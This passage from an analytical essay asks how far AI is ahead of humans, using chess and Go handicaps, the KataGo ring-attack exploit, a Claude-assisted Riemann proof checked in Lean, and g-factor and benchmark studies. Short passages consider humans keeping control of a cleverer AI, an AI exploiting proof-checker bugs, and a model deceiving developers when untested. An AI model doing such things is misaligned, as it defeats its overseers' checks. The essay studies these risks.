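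In 2024 the network for knight odds played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus ten seconds a move. It won 14, drew two and lost two (Leela Chess Zero, 2024). The program has also played without one of its rooks against grandmasters from the world's top 50 in fast games, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 39 wins, 11 draws and nine losses in these games. That is 44.5 points from 59 games, or 0.754 per game, which implies a lead of 195 points over opponents whose average rating was 2714, and so a performance rating of 2909.

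Starting without a queen is too large a handicap for Leela Chess Zero against a strong grandmaster who has time to think. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the program, playing with this handicap, performed at ratings from 2000, the level of a strong club player, to 2700, the level of a leading grandmaster, depending on the time limit. The program and the handicap were the same, so the effect of a skill gap depends heavily on whether the weaker side has time to check for blunders. With a large enough handicap, skill makes no difference, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

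Material isn't a perfect unit either. The Jerusalem report estimates that if removing a particular pawn is a handicap of 1, removing a knight is about 3, a rook about 4 and a queen about 8. Removing both rooks should then be about the same handicap as removing the queen, but Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks.

Go has its own handicap, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. One amateur rank is worth roughly one stone, and Grace notes that ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 7 dan, a range of about 36 stones. In 2018 the program Fine Art gave Ke Jie two stones and won. Top professionals now seem to need two or three stones against the best programs. Measured in stones, AI's lead over the best humans is less than a tenth of the best humans' lead over a beginner, a much smaller share than the 40% for chess. But a stone matters more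 between strong players, who waste less of the advantage, so stones aren't equal steps either.

The handicap test counts against the toddler comparison. An adult with only a king and two rooks would probably beat a three-year-old who had a full set but barely knew how the pieces move. The best engine can't beat a grandmaster with anything close to that handicap. Machines are clearly better at chess than the best humans, but they aren't as far ahead of them as adults are of toddlers.

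Handicap games are also relevant to whether intelligence leads to power, because an AI trying to take control would start with less than people have. They show that starting with more isn't always enough to win, and that a rook's worth of advantage can disappear within minutes. A player who is ahead on material can protect the lead by exchanging pieces, which leaves fewer chances for tricks. A commenter in the thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* says that the program avoids such exchanges and plays the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest. People who wanted to keep control of a cleverer AI might similarly benefit from slowing things down and keeping them simple.

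The chess analogy could overstate an AI's advantage, because a grandmaster can't ask ten colleagues for help, refuse to play or unplug the computer, while people outside the game might be able to. It could also understate the advantage, because both chess players know all the rules and can see every piece, whereas an AI outside the game might find options that its opponents didn't know existed.

### A blind spot in Go programs

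In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network it could also use when choosing moves, until it found positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though human amateurs could easily beat it.

In its main trick, the attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, which the attacker gradually surrounds from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save, and then loses all of it at once. A human beginner can see the danger once someone points it out.

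Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked bot that ran on KataGo. He also won after giving it nine extra stones, though normally no human could beat such a program while giving it any handicap.

No set of Elo ratings can fit these results, because the attacker would have to be rated both above and below human amateurs. Its 97% score implies that it is about 600 points above KataGo, which is far above amateurs, yet amateurs are above the attacker. Elo ratings summarise results well when everyone plays roughly the same kind of game, but they can fail badly when someone looks for one opponent's weakness.

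KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two others: repeatedly training the program against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. All three helped against the old attack, but new attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three repaired versions, respectively. Most of these attackers had found another version of the ring trick. So a superhuman program can keep a weakness even after its developers know what it is.

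Toddlers do something a little like this to adults when they discover by trial and error that screaming in a supermarket gets them chocolate, without having to understand why it works. But the attacker could play a huge number of games against an opponent that never learned from losing, whereas a parent notices the pattern and can leave the shop. Adults have some blind spots that remain even when they know about them, such as optical illusions, but a toddler would have trouble exploiting these.

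People facing a more capable AI would be better placed than the toddler if they could experiment on a copy of it, as the Go researchers did, but worse placed if the AI could learn from their attempts or if they had only one chance. Blind spots are evidence that a big lead doesn't guarantee control, but they don't particularly favour the weaker side, because AI could also search for blind spots in people.

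### From FrontierMath to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has no rating list that covers both people and machines. The nearest thing is a benchmark, FrontierMath, which Epoch AI built from problems with answers that a computer can check. Mathematicians wrote its hardest part, Tier 4, to be about as difficult as research. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

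We can put this improvement on the same scale as the toddler and the adult. If all the problems were equally hard, the Rasch model would give

ln(0.976 / 0.024) − ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.71 + 2.94 = 6.65 units of log-odds,

or about 61 W points, the same as the gap between the toddler and the adult. In that sense, AI models went through a toddler-sized improvement in 14 months. If the problems vary in difficulty, as they surely do, the real improvement was larger.

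Few people would call the best models of July 2025 toddlers compared with those of September 2026, although the arithmetic is the same for both gaps. The earlier models could already discuss the problems they failed to solve. The number also covers only one kind of task, whereas an adult is ahead of a toddler at nearly everything. Tier 4 has almost no unsolved problems left, so it can't measure how far AI will go beyond that level.

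The Riemann hypothesis was a much harder test, and it was not designed for AI. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the hypothesis, all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he found with the company's model Claude.

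*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's announcement. The work took about six weeks, from a related result that OpenAI published on 6 October to a proof of a more general hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge had noticed two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy" problem and thought they could be combined. He steered Claude to a corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps, including working out how long a chain of one particular construction needed to be. Parts of the argument use mathematics that Alpöge hasn't mastered, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

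This division of labour doesn't fit the toddler comparison well, because a toddler can't point an adult towards the right approach to a hard problem. But Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and most people would have had as little to contribute as a toddler. Because the expert and the model worked together, the result doesn't show how far either would have got alone.

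It's also hard to say how far ahead of human mathematicians the proof was. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself says the draft has a number of problems and is far from ready. AI's lead on this problem might be a few months or years if he can repair the draft, but otherwise we can't tell how long people would have needed.

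### Finding a proof and checking it

Most people need a while to find the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but only a few seconds to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Mathematical proofs can also be easier to check than to find, if they are written in enough detail. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking.

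Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. It ran to about 17 million lines. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct after four checks:

1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts had already examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had tried it without errors.
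3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers in different programming languages agreed.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers took less than 28 minutes to check the full proof. On 25 November, an Anthropic team and Claude posted a version with only about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this version also passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

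Mathematicians could confirm a proof that they hadn't been able to find, and they didn't have to trust Claude to do so, because a valid proof is valid even if its author is careless or hostile. A toddler has no comparable way to check an adult's work. A three-year-old can't check a parent's tax return, and has no machine that could do it for them.

People still have to get the statement right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line attempt in Lean to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The attempt looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this at once, but other statements are much harder to read. The AI-written proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines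 of definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

A checker can also have bugs, and an AI might find it easier to exploit one than to prove the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an AI agent try this without someone asking it to. But AI models found a spate of bugs in proof checkers in 2026, so he built a checker that is formally proved not to accept false theorems. The communities used it on the Riemann proof. Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of models that found the proof. Other people can run the same checkers without Claude, which makes this overlap less of a concern.

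Checking the proof didn't make people understand it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written-out version would run to about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein has used AI to draft a readable 265-page guide, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

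The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, so this one hardly deserves the name. That seems too strict, since the hypothesis is now known to be true and mathematicians can build on it. But their complaint points to a way people would resemble toddlers, who can know that pressing a switch turns on the light without knowing why. If humans had to supervise an AI's plans, following its reasoning would help them notice dangers they hadn't thought to check for.

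Outside mathematics, checking is rarely this complete. Codebreaking is an exception, because someone who claims to have broken a code can prove it by reading a secret message. Tests of a computer program cover only the cases the tester thought of. A trial can show that a drug works better than a placebo, but it takes years and may miss rare side effects. When an AI advises a government on how to avoid a war, nobody can run the same year twice to test the advice. Waiting for results also fails as a safeguard if the first bad result is a disaster.

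AI may advance fastest in fields where people can check its work, because developers can use the same checks to train it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams points out that this ability may not extend much beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. If Williams is right, people will be able to check AI's work in many of the areas where it is furthest ahead.

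Yudkowsky doesn't find this comforting, because he thinks improvements to AI can be tested too. Developers can measure whether a new training method produces a model that scores higher, and an AI could search for such methods as it searched for a proof. But developers couldn't tell from a higher score whether the new model would deceive them when they weren't testing it.

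## Whether one general factor ranks language models

Chess ratings and FrontierMath scores each cover a single field. Measuring an AI's general intelligence requires combining scores from many fields, and the obvious method to try is the one psychologists use for people. Several groups of researchers have applied it to language models since 2023, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, and how much of that pattern a single factor can explain.

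### From correlations to a share of variance

Suppose that many models take three benchmarks and that their scores have these (invented) correlations:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

First, rescale the scores so that each benchmark has a variance of 1, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. The total variance is then 3. Next, find the weighted sum of the three scores that spreads the models out most. Larger weights would always produce more spread, so divide the variance of the sum by the total of the squared weights. The best weights here are 5 for mathematics, 5 for coding and 4 for reading. Their squares add up to 66, and the variance of the weighted sum is

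66 + 2 × (5 × 5 × 0.85 + 5 × 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 4 × 0.5) = 148.5.

Dividing 148.5 by 66 gives 2.25. This weighted sum, which statisticians call the first principal component, therefore explains 2.25/3 = 75% of the variance.

The first component would explain a third of the variance even if the three benchmarks were uncorrelated, or a quarter if there were four, so the percentage overstates how much the benchmarks have in common. Psychologists often prefer factor analysis, which first sets aside the variance specific to each test and so usually gives a lower percentage for the same scores. Percentages from studies that use different methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

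### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors explained the scores better than one. The researchers interpreted them as comprehension (33% of the variance), predicting the next word of a text (31%) and reasoning (17%). Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, which is hard to explain with a single ability. However, 29 models is a very small sample for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. A second method that copes better with small samples produced similar factors.

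A much larger sample gave a simpler picture. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 were left. All 12 of their tests correlated positively with each other, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human tests. To get the general factor's share of the variance, they squared each test's loading, which is its correlation with the factor, added up the squares and divided by the number of tests:

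7.87 / 12 ≈ 65.6%.

The choice of tests probably made the factor look stronger, because all 12 tests used text and nine drew their questions from the same collection of exams. But Ilić and Gignac point out that even the verbal tests in a standard human battery correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Language models therefore appear to have a stronger general factor than people do.

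It may be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by release date and calculated the first component's share separately for each period, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
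| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all took the same approach of making models bigger, and then began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But the 64% provides almost no evidence of a decline, because with only four models, three components always explain all of the variance, and the first would explain at least a third of it even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test this result statistically. The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, though it still compares only eight models with seven. Some of the decline may also be due to high scores. Once most models score around 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and partly noise, which lowers the correlations.

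He also removed the first component from a set of five benchmarks and found that the leftover correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this to mean that models trade some abilities off against others, but arithmetic alone would produce much the same result. If we subtract a student's average mark from each of their five marks, the remainders must add up to zero, so they can't all be high together. With five equally weighted benchmarks whose remainders vary equally, the leftover correlations average exactly −0.25.

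### Why models' scores rise together

In a sample of children aged three to 18, vocabulary, arithmetic skill and shoe size would correlate strongly. A statistician could extract a strong general factor from them, but it would mostly reflect age.

Release date has a similar effect on models. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Krakauer removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So release date explains part of the factor, but models that score well for their release date on one benchmark still tend to do so on the others.

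Another candidate is size, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model's network. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlates with size at 0.54, and the gains level off as models get larger. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this problem using 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning questions. Construct validity means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Standard factor analysis doesn't account for model size, so an effect of size can look like an ability. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores. It fitted the data better than standard factor analysis, and the dominant factor, which had apparently reflected size, disappeared.

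The general factor may still be real. Larger models may be better at nearly everything, in which case size is a cause of general ability and not an alternative explanation. Size also can't account for all the differences between models, because companies have since improved their models a great deal by training them to reason. Kearns's result mainly shows that we can't tell what a general factor measures from its strength alone.

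Kearns also asks whether language models form a population. Companies tend to release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the set of available models changes much faster than a human population does. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers know which benchmarks customers look at. A general factor could come from these shared industry practices.

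Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both. In Epoch AI's data, the first component explains about half the variance. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, because they were better at using computers to carry out tasks than at vision or advanced mathematics. The essay treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on computer use.

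In a deep world, a model far ahead of people in mathematics and coding will probably be good at persuasion too, while in a contingent world it might be good at persuasion only if someone trained it for that. Correlations between benchmarks are only slight evidence of separate abilities. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

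### Two populations and one line

Both people and language models, then, have a general factor. It is tempting to conclude that it is the same factor and that the best models are simply further along it. An invented example shows why this doesn't follow:

| Test-taker | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Person 2 | 20 | 50 |
| Person 3 | 30 | 60 |
| Model 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 20 |
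| Model 3 | 80 | 30 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the three people and among the three models, so one factor explains all the variance within each group. But the weakest model has twice the best person's score on test A, while the weakest person scores higher than the best model on test B. Across all six, the correlation between the tests is about −0.69. If the two scores are simply added, Model 3 ranks first with 110 points to Person 3's 90. If test B counts double, Person 3 ranks first with 150 points to Model 3's 140.

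A factor summarises how the members of one group differ from each other. Separate factors for people and models therefore don't show where a member of one group would rank in the other. Stronger factors wouldn't help, since both are already perfect in this example.

Comparing scores across groups requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic test with long word problems might lack this property, because a recent immigrant could misread a question that a native speaker with the same arithmetic ability would understand.

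In a simple factor model, the expected score on a test is

expected score = τ + λθ,

where θ is ability, λ is how strongly the score responds to ability, and τ is the expected score when θ is zero. Researchers usually check for invariance in stages. They first check that the same tests cluster together in both groups, then that each test has the same λ in both, and then that it has the same τ. Imagine two bathroom scales that both respond correctly to changes in weight, although one reads five kilograms too high. Each can show how much heavier one person is than another, but comparing a reading from one with a reading from the other gives the wrong answer. The scales have the same λ and different values of τ.

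The toddler comparison needs both to match, because it compares a gap between two humans with a gap between a human and an AI.

Some evidence suggests that people and models fail the first check. Ilić and Gignac expected their tests to form four clusters taken from a theory of human abilities: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. The statistical model with these clusters gave impossible results, including negative variances, and they ended up with the general factor plus one cluster that mixed reading with knowledge. This isn't a direct test of invariance, because they had no human scores on the same tests and had to judge which ability each test measured.

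Haznitrama and colleagues compared people and models on the same tasks. One was a matrix test, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece in a grid of patterns. People got 81% right when the patterns were pictures but 43–44% when they were strings of symbols. The models tended to do better with text than with pictures. In another task, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without looking in the same place twice. With a full record of their earlier moves, people scored nearly 100%, while several models scored close to zero on the hard picture version.

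The researchers then checked whether the conditions that were hard for people were also hard for each of ten models. The correlation with people was 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, about the same as between two typical people, but near zero or negative for the other eight models. The human samples had only 9 to 11 people, except for the picture matrices, where the human score came from an earlier study. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also the strongest models tested, so the conditions that are hard for people may also be hard for stronger models. That would remove one obstacle to a common scale, though two groups can have the same order of task difficulty and still differ in λ and τ.

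### IQ tests for AI systems

People give AI systems IQ tests anyway. The best-known scores come from TrackingAI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott, which uses a free online test from the Norwegian branch of the high-IQ society Mensa. OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the test's 35 questions right in 2024, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. Jaš (2025) found that models released within the previous year often scored in the top tenth of the human distribution. By April 2026, two models shared the top score of 145, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026). That is the highest score the test awards, so it can't measure performance above that level.

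The test's questions are public, so a model's training data may include them or discussions of the answers. Lott therefore wrote another set of questions and kept them offline. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one. About one person in 120 scores at least 136, and about one in seven scores at least 116. AIgazine reports scores of 136 and 126 for xAI's Grok-4 Expert Mode. Memorised answers could explain the lower offline scores, but so could harder questions or a different way of converting correct answers into IQ points.

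Another problem is that Mensa's puzzles are pictures, and Lott at first described them in words because the models couldn't see them. The human scores behind the IQ scale come from people who looked at the pictures. People found the matrix test of Haznitrama and colleagues much harder in symbols than in pictures, so a model that reads a description isn't taking quite the same test.

Suppose we solved all these problems and a model scored 130 on new questions. It would have answered as many correctly as a person who outscores about 98% of the population. That would be good evidence that it can work out unfamiliar visual rules. A few years ago, no language model could do this nearly as well.

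When we hear that a new colleague has an IQ of 130, we expect them not only to be good at puzzles but also to learn the job quickly, follow a complicated argument and remember what we told them last week. These expectations are reasonable because such abilities correlate among people. For a model, we would need separate evidence that puzzle scores predict the same things. Haznitrama and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) between models' scores on the picture matrices and their average on standard benchmarks. They tested no more than ten models, so the true correlation could be quite different, but the result gives little support for using the matrices to measure general ability in models, even though psychologists regard them as one of the best single measures of human g.

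The score could also understate a model's abilities. A model that misread the pictures might score 90 and still write better software than most professional programmers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single scale already exists for comparing models only with each other. A benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, so no one benchmark can cover both the weak models of a few years ago and the strongest ones today. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to join many benchmarks into one scale using models tested on more than one of them, much as publishers of intelligence tests use shared items to put toddlers and adults on one scale. Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

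Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. A model with capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the Rasch model with one addition, the slope, which lets some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at the same time by looking for values that fit the known scores. It doesn't use release dates or model sizes.

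Epoch AI then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. These values are arbitrary, and although they resemble IQs, 100 doesn't stand for an average human. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores about 161, with a plausible range from 158 to 170. Its lead over GPT-5 is therefore a little more than half of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The toddler comparison also compares the sizes of two gaps, and on this scale such a comparison has a definite meaning.

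The meaning of a gap in scores depends on the formula, though. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but its effect on the odds of success varies by benchmark. A 20-point lead multiplies those odds by about 67 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, but by only about five on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, 20 points would mean tasks 16 times as long, and a steady rise on the index would mean exponential growth in task length. As with log-odds and plain odds, the scores can't be used to tell which measure is better.

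General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tried to add people to the scale by treating groups of humans as models. With all 38 benchmarks included, average humans were rated as more capable than experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests that are easy for humans but were hard for AI, so the method rated them highly, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. Missing data caused some of the problem. Assuming that experts would get full marks on the easiest tests moved most expert groups back above average people, although average people were still rated too high.

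They then removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for AI. On the original scale of the Rosetta Stone method, where the numbers are much smaller than on the published index, this gave a sensible order:

| Group or model | Capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled person from another field | 1.54 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 |
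| Top human performer | 4.53 |

On these numbers, GPT-5's lead over the average human is more than twice the average human's distance from a skilled person in another field. The human figures are fragile, since most groups have only two to four scores. The top performer combines two people, a winner of three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a leading player of a game about working out where photographs were taken, and presumably neither could match the other in the other's field. More seriously, the researchers got a single line by leaving out tasks where what is hard for people differs from what is hard for models. That is reasonable for comparing them on technical questions, but it can't show that the line exists for intelligence in general.

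Toddlers can't be placed on this scale either. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustments that make the benchmarks comparable. A three-year-old wouldn't qualify because they can't read the questions. The index may be able to estimate how far an AI is ahead of an adult on technical questions, but it can't estimate how far the adult is ahead of the toddler.

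## Scoring AI on a profile of human abilities

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines whatever benchmarks AI developers already use. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead base their measure on human abilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They score models on ten abilities and add up the scores.

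### The theory behind the list

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major human intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists built it by factor analysis. They gave people many tests, grouped the tests whose scores correlated most strongly, and then looked at how the groups correlated. The theory has three levels: narrow abilities at the bottom, such as remembering which name goes with which face; broad abilities in the middle, such as working memory; and g at the top. The psychologist Kevin McGrew merged two earlier theories into a version with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). McGrew worked on the Woodcock-Johnson tests and is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

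Like g, the list reflects only how people differ from each other, so it can miss abilities that nearly everyone has. Almost all adults know what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, so asking about it wouldn't help rank them, but an AI might not know. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by adding common-sense questions, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

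### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues left out smell, touch and movement, and counted storing memories and retrieving them as two abilities. Each of the ten is worth 10 points, which they divide among smaller parts. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2 points each. The scores for two of OpenAI's models are:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
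|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Storing a memory means learning something new and still knowing it later, such as the name of someone the user introduced yesterday. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this ability because they stop learning once their training ends. They also lost points on retrieval because they often make things up. A third of GPT-5's 30-point improvement over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked.

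The AGI score stops at the level of a highly proficient adult, so, like mental age, it can't show how far an AI is ahead of adults. GPT-5 already has the maximum 10 points for mathematics, and a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same. A three-year-old would get almost nothing for mathematics or reading, but might score higher than GPT-5 for storing memories. Many three-year-olds remember where their grandmother keeps the biscuits, which might earn them a point or two.

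For some abilities, it is easy to raise a test's ceiling. The standard Wechsler test for adults asks people to remember lists of up to nine digits, while *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a version for AI with lists of up to 1,600 items. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits and a three-year-old two or three. If an AI managed 1,600, its lead over the adult would be several hundred times the adult's lead over the toddler. This is a rare case where the toddler comparison has a natural unit and would clearly be true. But remembering long numbers has little to do with why adults are in charge of children. The two tests also differ slightly, since people have to repeat the digits while the AI picks the right list from four options.

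### Different weights, different totals

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. They concede that other weights would be reasonable and that the total "could be misleading", since a model that scored 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the evidence for the theory of human abilities doesn't support the choices Hendrycks and colleagues made in applying it to AI, such as how to adapt the tests and weight them.

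In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weights amount to a strong claim that every ability matters equally. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that can't retain anything will never build on its experience. He suggests basing the weights on both how strongly each ability correlates with g in people and a judgement about which abilities the others depend on. In his illustrative version, reasoning counts for 14% of the total and speed for 6%.

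With his weights applied to the table, GPT-4 scores 30% and GPT-5 scores 64%. GPT-5's score goes up partly because he lowers the weight of storing memories from 10% to 7%. This is odd, since he criticised equal weights for penalising a complete lack of memory too little. The lower weight probably comes from the correlations with g, which reflect differences between people, and almost nobody who takes these tests is unable to form memories.

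In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) criticises the averaging because it lets a strength make up for a weakness. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 about 16%. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%, so the result depends mostly on the number chosen to replace the zero.

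Fourati's preferred measure averages over a range of formulas, from the plain average to stricter ones, and scores GPT-4 at 7% and GPT-5 at 24%. Fourati supports it by noting that 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. One similar number is weak evidence. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.5 at 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2026, and it would be surprising if models' profiles had evened out that quickly.

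The choice of formula also changes how the gaps compare, even though each model's scores on the individual abilities are nearly the same in all three calculations. With equal weights, GPT-5 is 30 points above GPT-4 and 43 points below a proficient adult. With Reynolds's weights, the two gaps are almost the same, at 34 and 36 points. On Fourati's measure, they are 17 and 76 points.

### Kelly's objection and strange intelligence

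Kevin Kelly thinks it is a mistake to look for a total at all. In a 2017 essay, he complained that people draw intelligence as a single line, like loudness in decibels. He compares this to the old idea of an evolutionary ladder with humans at the top, although every living species has been evolving for equally long. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions. He expects AI systems to think differently from us, but not necessarily to be above us.

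His animal examples show that some minds are hard to rank, but not that ranking is always impossible. Most people would readily rank a dolphin above a clam in intelligence. And if "smarter" were meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions, it would also be meaningless to call an adult smarter than a toddler.

Kelly also compares intelligence to physical strength. Machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This is true, but machines still do most of the world's digging and lifting. An AI can also use other programs, so a language model that is mediocre at chess can run a chess engine.

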